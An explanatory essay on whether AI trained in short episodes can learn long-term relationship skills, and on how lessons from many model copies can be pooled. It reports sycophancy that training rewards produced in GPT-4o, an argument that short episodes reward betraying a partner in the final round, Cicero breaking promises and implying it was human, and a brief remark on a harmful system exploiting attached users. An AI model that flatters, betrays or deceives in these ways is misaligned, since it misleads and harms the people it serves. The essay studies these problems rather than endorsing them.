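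Changing the weights of two signals can make training encourage flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70.

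OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If the ratings favoured flattery during training, they would favour it in the test too, so a good result provided little independent evidence.

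Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. The company went with the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

There is only limited evidence that the episode was a case of late consequences, though OpenAI's phrase about short-term feedback makes it sound like a clear one. The company saw the problem within two days of the full release, and the testers had noticed something even earlier. OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts that people who liked the new version in April liked it less by June. The early measure seems to have been wrong from the start, and a better one could have revealed the fault without delay. Prolonged use of a flattering chatbot may do further harm that no single conversation shows.

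OpenAI responded partly by adding better quick measures, much as the chatbot company could add a question about trust to its survey. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases and hold back a model over such behaviour even if the A/B results were good. OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which it can measure only by waiting, or estimate from something that predicts it.

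### Checking a signal while the model changes

Frequent updates make surrogates harder to check. If a company updated its model every five hours, a result that took a year to arrive would describe a model about 1,750 versions old. OpenAI Five's training suffered when its data was only a few minutes out of date. A surrogate can remain valid over longer delays, though, as long as the link between early and late results stays the same.

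Companies often keep some users on an old version of a product for months and compare them with everyone else. If everyone else keeps receiving updates, the comparison measures the combined effect of those updates. A rise in cancellations might come from an update in February, another in May, or the two together. Sigerson and colleagues list separating these effects as an open problem.

A developer could start a new comparison every month, each with a small group of users who stay on that month's version for a year. After the first year, a result would arrive every month. The users in these groups would miss a year of improvements, and each result would be about an old model. The comparisons would be useful for faults that persist across versions, such as too much praise. But if training produced a way of pleasing users that was absent from earlier versions, the old results would not show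 how it affected users after a year.

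## Can relationship-building be learned from brief encounters?

Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company this week may tire of it within a month or come to depend on it, and this week's ratings would show neither change. But building a relationship takes several skills, and a brief encounter can teach some of them much better than others.

| Skill | What a brief encounter can show | What it leaves out |
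|---|---|---|
| Reading a person | Whether a guess about someone's mood or wishes was right | How the same person behaves when things go badly |
| Making a good first impression | Nearly everything | Whether the impression lasts |
| Remembering | Whether the AI can use a record of the past | Which of today's details will matter in a year |
| Keeping promises | What the AI promises | What it does once breaking the promise pays |
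| Repairing trust | How someone reacts to an apology | Whether they rely on the AI again |
| Judging when a relationship has changed | Very little without a record of how things were | Whether the judgement was right |

Many brief encounters help most with learning to read people. If an AI tells a customer that she sounds worried about a deadline, she can correct it within seconds. A million customers also vary far more than one person's colleagues do.

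To judge whether a relationship is changing, an AI needs to know what it was like before, but it can learn this from records. A client who takes a day to answer an email may be losing interest, or may always reply that slowly. An AI instance can tell which by reading the last fifty emails.

Promises are harder to learn about, because breaking one often has a quick benefit and a slow cost.

### How an early ending rewards betrayal

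Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two partners separately choose whether to cooperate with or exploit the other. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If only one exploits, that partner earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both exploit, which is called mutual defection, each earns 1.

In a single round, exploiting always earns more, whatever the other partner does. In a repeated game, a partner can retaliate. The harshest kind of partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. Let δ be the weight of the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is then worth

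3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and exploiting the partner now, followed by mutual defection forever, is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The weight δ can also stand for the chance that the partners will meet again. A chance of 0.5 each time means two meetings on average, so with these payoffs even a short relationship can be worth protecting. The relationship has to be longer if the partners have more to gain by exploiting each other. If exploiting a partner earned 100 points, δ would have to be at least 97/99, which means an average of about 50 meetings.

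An AI trained in short episodes may never experience the retaliation. These are its total points against a partner who retaliates forever, without discounting:

| Rounds in the episode | Always cooperate | Exploit from the first round | Exploit only in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 32 |

An AI trained on one-round episodes would learn to exploit people, even if it had a million of them. Three rounds are enough for it to learn that exploiting people from the start is a mistake. But however long the episode is, the AI scores best by betraying its partner in the last round, because the episode ends before the partner can respond. If partners also learn, they will expect this and stop cooperating one round earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side cooperates even in the first round.

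A developer can correct for the early ending by adding an estimate of the value of later rounds, as temporal-difference learning does. With δ at 0.9, the relationship is worth 30 points from the next round on if trust is intact and 10 if trust is lost. A one-round episode then scores 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 for exploiting, so the AI can learn from a single round that cooperating is better. But the developer could calculate the 30 and the 10 only because the example specifies how the partner will behave. With real people, someone has to observe what happens after a betrayal to estimate these values.

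Real people also forgive. At a weight of 0.9, a partner who retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again would still deter betrayal. The exploiter gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in each round of retaliation, for a discounted loss of 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. An episode has to include the betrayal and both rounds of retaliation to show this loss, and further rounds to show whether trust has returned. If the partners make one deal every three months, the first three rounds alone span half a year.

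### Persuading strangers

AI can already outdo skilled people at persuasion in a single conversation with no later contact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

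Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

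In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers in the third experiment, from a British firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. People also develop this kind of expertise through many brief encounters, so it is a natural skill for an AI to learn in short episodes.

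The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Participants were also very poor at telling when a persuader had made false claims, which they would have more time to discover in a relationship that lasts for months.

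In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Nobody had continued the conversations in the meantime, so the follow-up shows how long one meeting's influence lasts, but not whether an AI could maintain it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all the persuaders were strangers, and that people may listen more to someone they know and trust.

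Even a first impression can depend on how the encounter came about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares support from an AI and from a person in single chats of about 12 exchanges. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game *Diplomacy*, players negotiate in private, form alliances and then move at the same time. They don't have to keep their word. Meta's AI system Cicero, announced in 2022, could beat human experts at the game.

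*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, describes Cicero making a commitment that it never intended to keep. In another game, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. After a computer failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it gave an excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that Cicero had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. In two dozen games with human players, totaling more than 200 player-hours, Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy.

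A game of *Diplomacy* is longer than a single conversation, and a player who breaks a promise early may face several angry neighbours. But a betrayal near the end of the game may go unpunished, as in the last column of the table above. Good human players also betray their allies, so some of Cicero's broken deals may have been good play. Winning at *Diplomacy* is therefore weak evidence that an AI could keep someone's trust for years.

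### Rewards based on later results

Cicero could at least see the rest of the game. A chatbot whose training rewards only its next reply has little reason to ask a question now that will save the user time later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation:

reward for reply m = average of R(conversation so far + m + later turns)

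Here R scores the whole conversation on how engaging it is and how much progress it makes towards the user's goal, with a penalty for length. A second language model played the user and continued the conversation for one to three turns after each possible reply.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't give the details. A complete program based on guesses scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but a reply that asked for the details scored higher when the reward included the next two or three turns. The trained model learned to give up a little immediate helpfulness for a better result later. The habit carried over to a different kind of task, where the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model.

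Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant, in conversations of at least eight turns. Those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those using the original. But one participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. The benefits also all came within a single conversation, so this extends the period the reward covers by minutes.

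Consequences after the conversation can count too. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop, where the chatbot could see each product's features and the customer could not. One version learned from ratings of the advice alone. For the other, the simulation first revealed something about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed. A language model played the customers in training, and 200 people then tried the two versions:

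| Training | Rating after the advice (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots did about equally well on the first rating, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met the customer's needs when they didn't. The other also became more truthful on general tests, although all its training was about shopping. This transfer is the most encouraging result here for short training, because honesty learned in small transactions might carry over to long relationships, where it matters more.

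The method works best when the outcome is easy to determine. A simulator can look up a television's resolution in a product list, but it can't look up whether a customer will still trust the adviser after five years of purchases. Liang and colleagues expect that complex situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Simulated customers are also easier to please than real ones, so they may forgive an AI that a real customer would have left.

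### What four weeks of conversation reveal

Several recent trials followed people who talked to an AI repeatedly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

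By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

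People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. One short episode could hold that much conversation, but it would leave out the time between conversations, when people think things over, talk to friends and notice whether the advice worked.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing brief and repeated contact. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers made some versions of the AI act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal, by adjusting the numbers inside the model as it ran.

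In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. If the gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions. A developer who relied on the first session would have chosen the right version for that month but greatly overestimated its advantage.

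Other effects were detectable after a month of conversations but not after one. After the month, people who had talked to a warm version of the AI were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future than those who had talked to a cold version, and their belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points stronger. Running the one-conversation study with a million people might have revealed a tiny effect, but it would not have shown how much the effect would grow with repeated use.

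Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty, so direct comparisons between the two groups are less certain than comparisons within each. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, although four weeks is short for a relationship, it was long enough to change the results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, so a single session may end before there is a relationship to study.

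### Attachment is different from skill

These trials mostly measured effects on users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) likewise focuses on how close people feel to an AI companion and how attached and dependent they become. Such feelings matter, but people can also become attached to a television character, who does nothing to maintain the relationship.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's attachment to the AI grew while the quality of the relationship declined. Over the month, people became sadder at the end of their conversations, especially in the final week, but felt less understood. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

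Attachment also depended little on memory. Some versions of the AI could use a person's earlier chats. People noticed, but this had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, and little effect on most other measures. People could even mistake warmth for memory. Among those whose AI could not use earlier chats, people with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised.

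Researchers could test an AI's skill at sustaining a relationship by checking whether it kept its commitments, noticed when someone's wishes had changed, and regained trust after a mistake by correcting its behaviour. They could then compare it with a human tutor or adviser who had worked with similar people for equally long. None of these trials ran such a test. User ratings can't replace it, since people sometimes reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

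The nearest comparison comes from research on loneliness. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did in one set of experiments. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. People may get better results than AI over time, but participants had briefly met their peers in person first, and the AI may not have remembered earlier chats.

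A system with a harmful aim might not need much skill at building relationships. If it needed small favours from many strangers, brief persuasion could be enough, and people who became attached to it might be slower to question it. It would need far more skill to keep one well-placed insider cooperating for a year, through doubts, changed circumstances and the system's own mistakes.

### Remembering across sessions

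Developers can already give a new instance the records of a relationship, so researchers have built many tests of how well models use them. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of conversations. According to *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), it tests whether a system can find facts, combine information from several sessions, keep track of time, notice that information has changed and admit when the history doesn't contain the answer. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. *CueMem* (2026) reports that LightMem, an existing memory system, correctly answered 77% of the simplest questions and 67% of the questions about time.

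*MemOps* (2026) finds that models generally do worse on these tasks when they have to work from the whole history than when the relevant passages are placed nearby. More shared experience can therefore leave an AI with a worse grasp of what matters, unless it has a good way to select the relevant parts.

Most tests also use direct questions about facts. A friend has to realise without being asked that last month's bad news matters for today's invitation. *UTILMEM* (2026) comes closer to this by giving models requests that require combining information from several past sessions. It also includes irrelevant sessions that use similar words.

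An older experiment shows how an easy test can hide the difficulty. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had language models play pairs of characters through 40 social situations in a row. In one kind of situation, a character asks another to donate to a charity, and the second may refuse because of an earlier donation. After each situation, GPT-4 scored how well the characters had achieved their goals.

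When the models received full transcripts so far, their scores fell as the history grew, and they sometimes confused current goals with old ones. When they instead received a summary of 200 to 300 words for each situation, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly throughout. But most of the situations didn't require knowledge of the past. Goel and Zhu then wrote five that did, and the models' scores dropped sharply, while people who played the same situations did as well as before.

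All those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the experiment's lesson about training still applies. If an AI can succeed in nearly every episode by treating the other person as a stranger, training does little to teach it to use a shared history, even across 40 linked episodes.

### A life table for relationships

The best argument for relying on many brief encounters comes from demography. Demographers can estimate how long people live without following anyone from birth to death. Using a single year of data, they calculate the share of people at each age who survived the year, then multiply these shares together as if one group of newborns would live through every age at those rates. The result, called a life table, describes survival over a whole lifetime.

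An AI firm could do the same with relationships. Imagine that it has 5,000 clients, with 1,000 in each of their first five years. Over the next twelve months, these shares stay:

| Year of the relationship | Clients who stay |
|---|---|
| First | 70% |
| Second | 80% |
| Third | 90% |
| Fourth | 95% |
| Fifth | 95% |

The firm can multiply the five figures and conclude that about 45% of new clients will stay for five years. It could build similar tables for when clients first share a private worry, or how long they stay angry after a missed deadline. The firm would learn the typical course of a relationship within a year, while few people see enough relationships in a lifetime to know it this well.

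A life table doesn't show how to make a relationship last. Half of the fifth-year clients may have stayed because someone at the firm admitted a mistake to them in their first year, but the firm can't discover this without records that link the two years.

The table also requires data on relationships of every age. Demographers can measure deaths at 80 because some people are 80, but nobody has yet spent ten years talking to a chatbot like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Records of long relationships between people are only a partial substitute, since clients may forgive an AI less readily than a person, or confide in it sooner.

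Life tables also mislead when conditions change. A baby born today won't face today's death rates at 80, because medicine will have changed by then. Similarly, if an AI treats new clients differently from its predecessor, its fifth year with them may differ from the one in the table.

Some instances therefore have to keep a shared history with the same people, even if a new instance takes over each day with the previous one's notes. Ten years of conversation at five minutes a day comes to about 300 hours, less than two months of full-time work. A developer could collect a million such histories at the same time, but would still have to wait ten years to see how any of them turned out.

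## Can the lessons of separate copies be combined?

A million long histories improve a shared model only if the developer can combine what the separate instances learned. Hinton's copies do this by averaging their changes at every training step. Each of the several other methods can lose something different.

| Method | What the developer collects | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging gradients | The weight change that each copy's data calls for, at every step | Very little, but the copies must stay in constant contact |
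| Federated averaging | Each copy's weights after many steps | Accuracy, if the copies' data differ |
| Training on transcripts | Records of what the copies saw and did | Anything nobody recorded |
| Distillation | Guidance from specialised copies for one central model | Older skills that no specialist covers |
| Merging weights | The weights of finished specialists | Part of each specialist's skill |
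| Sharing notes | Written instructions | Skills that nobody can put into words |

A developer can connect events that different copies saw, such as a promise to a client and the client's later departure, by training the model on both transcripts together, but not by averaging the copies' weight changes.

### One round of federated averaging

Copies in a data centre can exchange their changes after every step, but phones can't. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, therefore let each phone do most of the training by itself. A round has four steps:

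1. A server sends the current weights to a group of phones.
2. Each phone takes several training steps on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights but keeps its data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting phones with more data more heavily, and starts the next round.

This needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step.

A model with a single weight w shows how combining copies can go wrong. Copy A works for a law firm, where the error is w², so the best value is 0. Copy B works for a hospital, where the error is 4(w − 1)², so the best value is 1 and missing it by the same amount produces four times as much error. The average of the two errors is lowest at w = 0.8.

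Suppose w starts at 0.5 and each copy takes two steps with a step size of 0.1. A moves to 0.40 and then 0.32, while B moves to 0.90 and then 0.98. The next round starts from their average, 0.65. Further rounds bring the shared weight to about 0.73, but never to 0.8. After two steps, B has nearly reached its own best value and hardly moves further, so the average no longer reflects how much more the hospital has to lose.

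This problem is called client drift, and it gets worse the longer the copies train apart:

| Steps between averages | Where the shared weight settles | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

*SCAFFOLD* (2019) proves that client drift can make federated averaging slower than ordinary training, and proposes a correction. At 0.8, A's data pull the weight down as hard as B's data pull it up. The method estimates each copy's pull and the average pull, then adjusts every local step by the difference, so both copies stay near 0.8. The proof holds however much the copies' data differ.

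But the corrected weight is only the best compromise. At 0.8, the error is still 0.64 for the law firm and 0.16 for the hospital, whereas separate weights would reduce both errors to zero.

### Combining specialists

Several AI developers now train separate specialists in fields such as coding, mathematics and tool use, then combine them into one central model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. All three developers use a form of distillation in which the central model attempts a task and the specialist for that field supplies the probability it would have given each possible next token. Training then moves the central model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

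Solar's developers didn't simply train the central model on the specialists' transcripts. Their report explains that those transcripts don't show what to do after the central model's own mistakes, because the specialists don't make the same ones. This may matter less than it sounds, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation did as well without the central model's own attempts.

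Distillation also doesn't transfer every specialist's skills equally well. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights learned from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but had difficulty learning from medical and tool-use specialists trained on example answers.

Merging the specialists' weights directly takes less compute, because it needs little or no further training. However, the KAT-Coder report describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one field makes another worse. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merging closed 67% of the gap between the original model and its image-and-text specialists. The paper also cites a simple merge of text specialists that closed less than half of the gap. Both papers used their merged models as starting points for distillation, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses merging only for this purpose.

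Agents seem to need special merging methods. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) merged three kinds of agent, trained separately for coding, memory and tool use, and found that standard methods made them worse. Reinforcement learning had changed only some of each agent's weights, and often different ones, so averaging diluted the changes. For example, if only the coding agent has changed a certain weight, by +0.06, averaging all three agents leaves a change of +0.02. A method designed to avoid this dilution had the best results on 9 of 12 tasks and beat the original specialists on average.

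*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning keep more of their performance after merging than models trained on example answers, though they could still lose some. *ARM* (2026) reports that merging can also damage the behaviour agents need in tasks with many turns. Its method for repairing this damage works only if the agents share an architecture, which copies of one model always do.

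This is good evidence that developers can combine about a dozen specialists when they choose the fields and train the specialists themselves. Millidge's "hive mind" would have to combine thousands of agents, each trained on whatever tasks its customers needed done.

### Sharing notes

Copies can also exchange written instructions, which people can read and which don't lose detail through averaging. In *SkillClaw* (2026), Ma, Yang and colleagues simulated eight users whose agents shared a library of these instructions, called skills. Each night for six days, another agent studied the day's sessions and proposed changes, and the system kept those that did better in tests. Scores rose in all four task categories, for example from 54% to 60% in social tasks and from 12% to 22% in creative ones.

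Most of the useful changes came early, and the system accepted no new skill after the third night. Some of the gains may be due to chance. The score for search tasks rose from 30% to 35%, and the score for safety tasks from 24% to 32%, after nights when the system only retested the skills it already had. Ma and colleagues compare later days with the first day, so their results don't show whether eight users taught the system more than one would have.

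*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compared agents that could copy from each other with agents that worked alone. When agents wrote and revised their own skills, access to others' skills helped one model learn sooner and let another learn with a third fewer tokens. But for the same number of tokens, agents with that access did not clearly outperform agents working alone, whichever model they used. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions.

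A simpler experiment suggests why. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs, and could look at what another agent had chosen and earned. In 93% of the cases where an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B used an option it had copied, that option was better than any it had found itself. But the group tried fewer options in total. A standard algorithm without a language model earned more when it could observe others, so the information about their choices and earnings was useful.

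These agents each pursued their own reward and decided when to copy others. A developer could instead tell some copies to keep exploring. Jha and colleagues tried a mild version of this by sometimes requiring agents to test a new option, but it didn't close the gap. Many copies may therefore discover much less than you would expect from their number if they share their findings too early.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

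*Branch and Consolidate* notes that a central model can lose some of its existing knowledge when it learns from new specialists. The developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra countered this by using an earlier version of the model as an extra teacher for subjects no specialist covered.

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) credits Dohare and colleagues (2024) with showing that this tends to happen after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Those experiments used problems based on images of handwritten digits. The 2026 paper, co-written by the same Millidge who wrote about the "hive mind", tests whether language models also lose plasticity.

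The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they made a copy of the model, trained it on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

At first, most of the larger models became quicker at learning Vietnamese, because knowing other languages helped. Every model eventually began to get slower. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

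T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits another study they cite, in which models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion.

For a model with a trillion weights, the same formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, more than developers use for most leading models. This estimate is very rough, because such a model would be over 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. The measured effects were also small. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before its decline began.

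Mixing the languages delayed the decline in one of the smaller models but did not prevent it, so sudden changes of subject aren't the only cause. As a possible remedy, Dohare and colleagues proposed resetting parts of the network that have become inactive. A developer who keeps the transcripts can also retrain an older version of the model on all of them, though this takes more computation each time.

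### What more robots bought

Patel expects each additional copy to add less than the one before. The best measurements of this come from robots, because researchers can train the same policy with fleets of different sizes.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes. They all used the same policy, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of video from just before the failure, found similar moments in other robots' successful attempts, and trained the policy more heavily on those.

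Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more total experience. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2%. The researchers then tested each trained version 120 times on two robots that had not supplied any data:

| Robots in training | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 32 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
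| 64 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The gains shrank, as Patel predicted. Going from 4 robots to 8 added 20 percentage points, while going from 64 to 96 added only about 3, which could be due to chance. But on average, each doubling removed about half of the remaining failures. This is close to the power law Patel suggested, with a much better rate than the 7% per doubling in the earlier example.

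That rate may not hold for other tasks or much larger fleets. When the robots assembled a stool, doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 raised success only from 92.5% to 93.3%. The curve also ends at 96 robots, so it doesn't show how much the millionth would add.

The small fleets made the policy worse than it had been at the start, possibly because their successful attempts were too few to cover all the ways the policy could fail. How the system pooled the data mattered too. With 16 robots, the success rate also fell below the starting level, to 64.2%, when the system drew equally on all successful attempts instead of favoring those most relevant to recent failures.

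More robots also save time, but less than they could in principle. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which learning speeds up in proportion to the number of copies. In *SOP* (2026), one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking grocery shelves, and four robots took 72 minutes. The paper calls this near-linear, but four times the robots made learning only 2.4 times as fast and used 65% more total robot time.

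*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found larger savings on a simple task, picking up a bowl. To reach 80% success, each robot needed 325 attempts in a fleet of two, 147 in a fleet of four and 64 in a fleet of eight. The total therefore fell from 650 attempts for the fleet of two to 512 for the fleet of eight. A robot learning alone needed only about as many attempts as each robot in the fleet of four, but it had to learn just one background, while the fleets had to learn a policy that worked in front of several.

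### General and local lessons

Lessons a copy learns in one place can be harmful in another. In an earlier stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people corrected the robots while the robots worked. When the corrections came from a single robot assembling a stool, success on other robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80%. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

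Much of an office worker's knowledge is equally local. Suppose 60% of firms want the finance team to approve every invoice, and the rest leave it to the head of each department. A shared model that learns only the more common rule will be wrong at the other 40% of firms, because averaging has removed the rule a new employee there would have to learn.

The usual reply is that developers can pool the general lessons and store the local ones separately. For example, the shared model would learn to find out who approves invoices, and each firm's notes would hold the answer. Pooling can also help developers tell the two kinds apart, because a fix that works for hundreds of users is more likely to be general than one that works for a single person. Ma and colleagues make this argument for combining sessions from many people.

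In *EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several clients each improved their own copy of the program that controls a shared agent's tools and checks its work. A language model then sorted the changes into those to apply everywhere, those to apply only to a client's own kind of work, and those to reject. In all five settings tested, the combined program did better on new tasks than both the original program and the best single client's version. The researchers say that adding more users would not have been enough on its own, because each copy might only have become more specialised.

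Skills that don't fit into notes could go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one customer. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. A low-rank adapter represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Together these have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the full grid, so a company could store a separate adapter for each customer. But a small adapter can make only a limited range of changes, and it may not hold everything an experienced employee learns.

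Customers may also refuse to share their sessions. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects firms to worry about becoming dependent on one AI company. Patel expects AI companies to respond by offering discounts for sharing or by withholding their best models from firms that refuse. Federated averaging offers some privacy because the data stay with the customer, but some customers may still refuse. If banks refuse and shops agree, the pooled model will learn much more about shops than about banks. Patel also asks how a developer could stop malicious users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that learns from everyone.

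### What has been published

Cursor's models are the clearest published example of a language product that updates shared weights from its customers' work, but the most detailed measurements come from robot fleets. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on the experience of 16 robots doing eight tasks, including making tea and restocking shelves. It reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the longest tasks, which took three to five minutes. These results suggest that one policy can learn several jobs without the see-saw effect becoming severe.

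The robot studies were closely supervised, though. During the run with 96 robots, staff judged every attempt and reset the workspace afterwards. A company whose AI agents work for customers would often have nobody to do either.

No one seems to have published an equivalent of the phone-packing results for language-model agents, measuring how well an agent does a job after learning from 1,000, 10,000 or a million users. Such results would be especially useful for jobs that last months, because even the longest robot tasks took less than ten minutes, so each robot could see within one attempt whether its early moves had worked.

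## How agents perform on long tasks today

The robots in those studies worked for minutes at a time, but language-model agents now attempt jobs that would take a person days. The agents' results test the third position, that training on short tasks can produce a model able to do long work. If that position is right, agents should be improving at long tasks as well as short ones, even when each step depends on what the agent found earlier.

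Agents have improved very quickly on self-contained programming tasks. They have had much more trouble running a shop or repeatedly extending the same program, tasks that are closer to the work people learn over months and years.

### How METR measures a task's length

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

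1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
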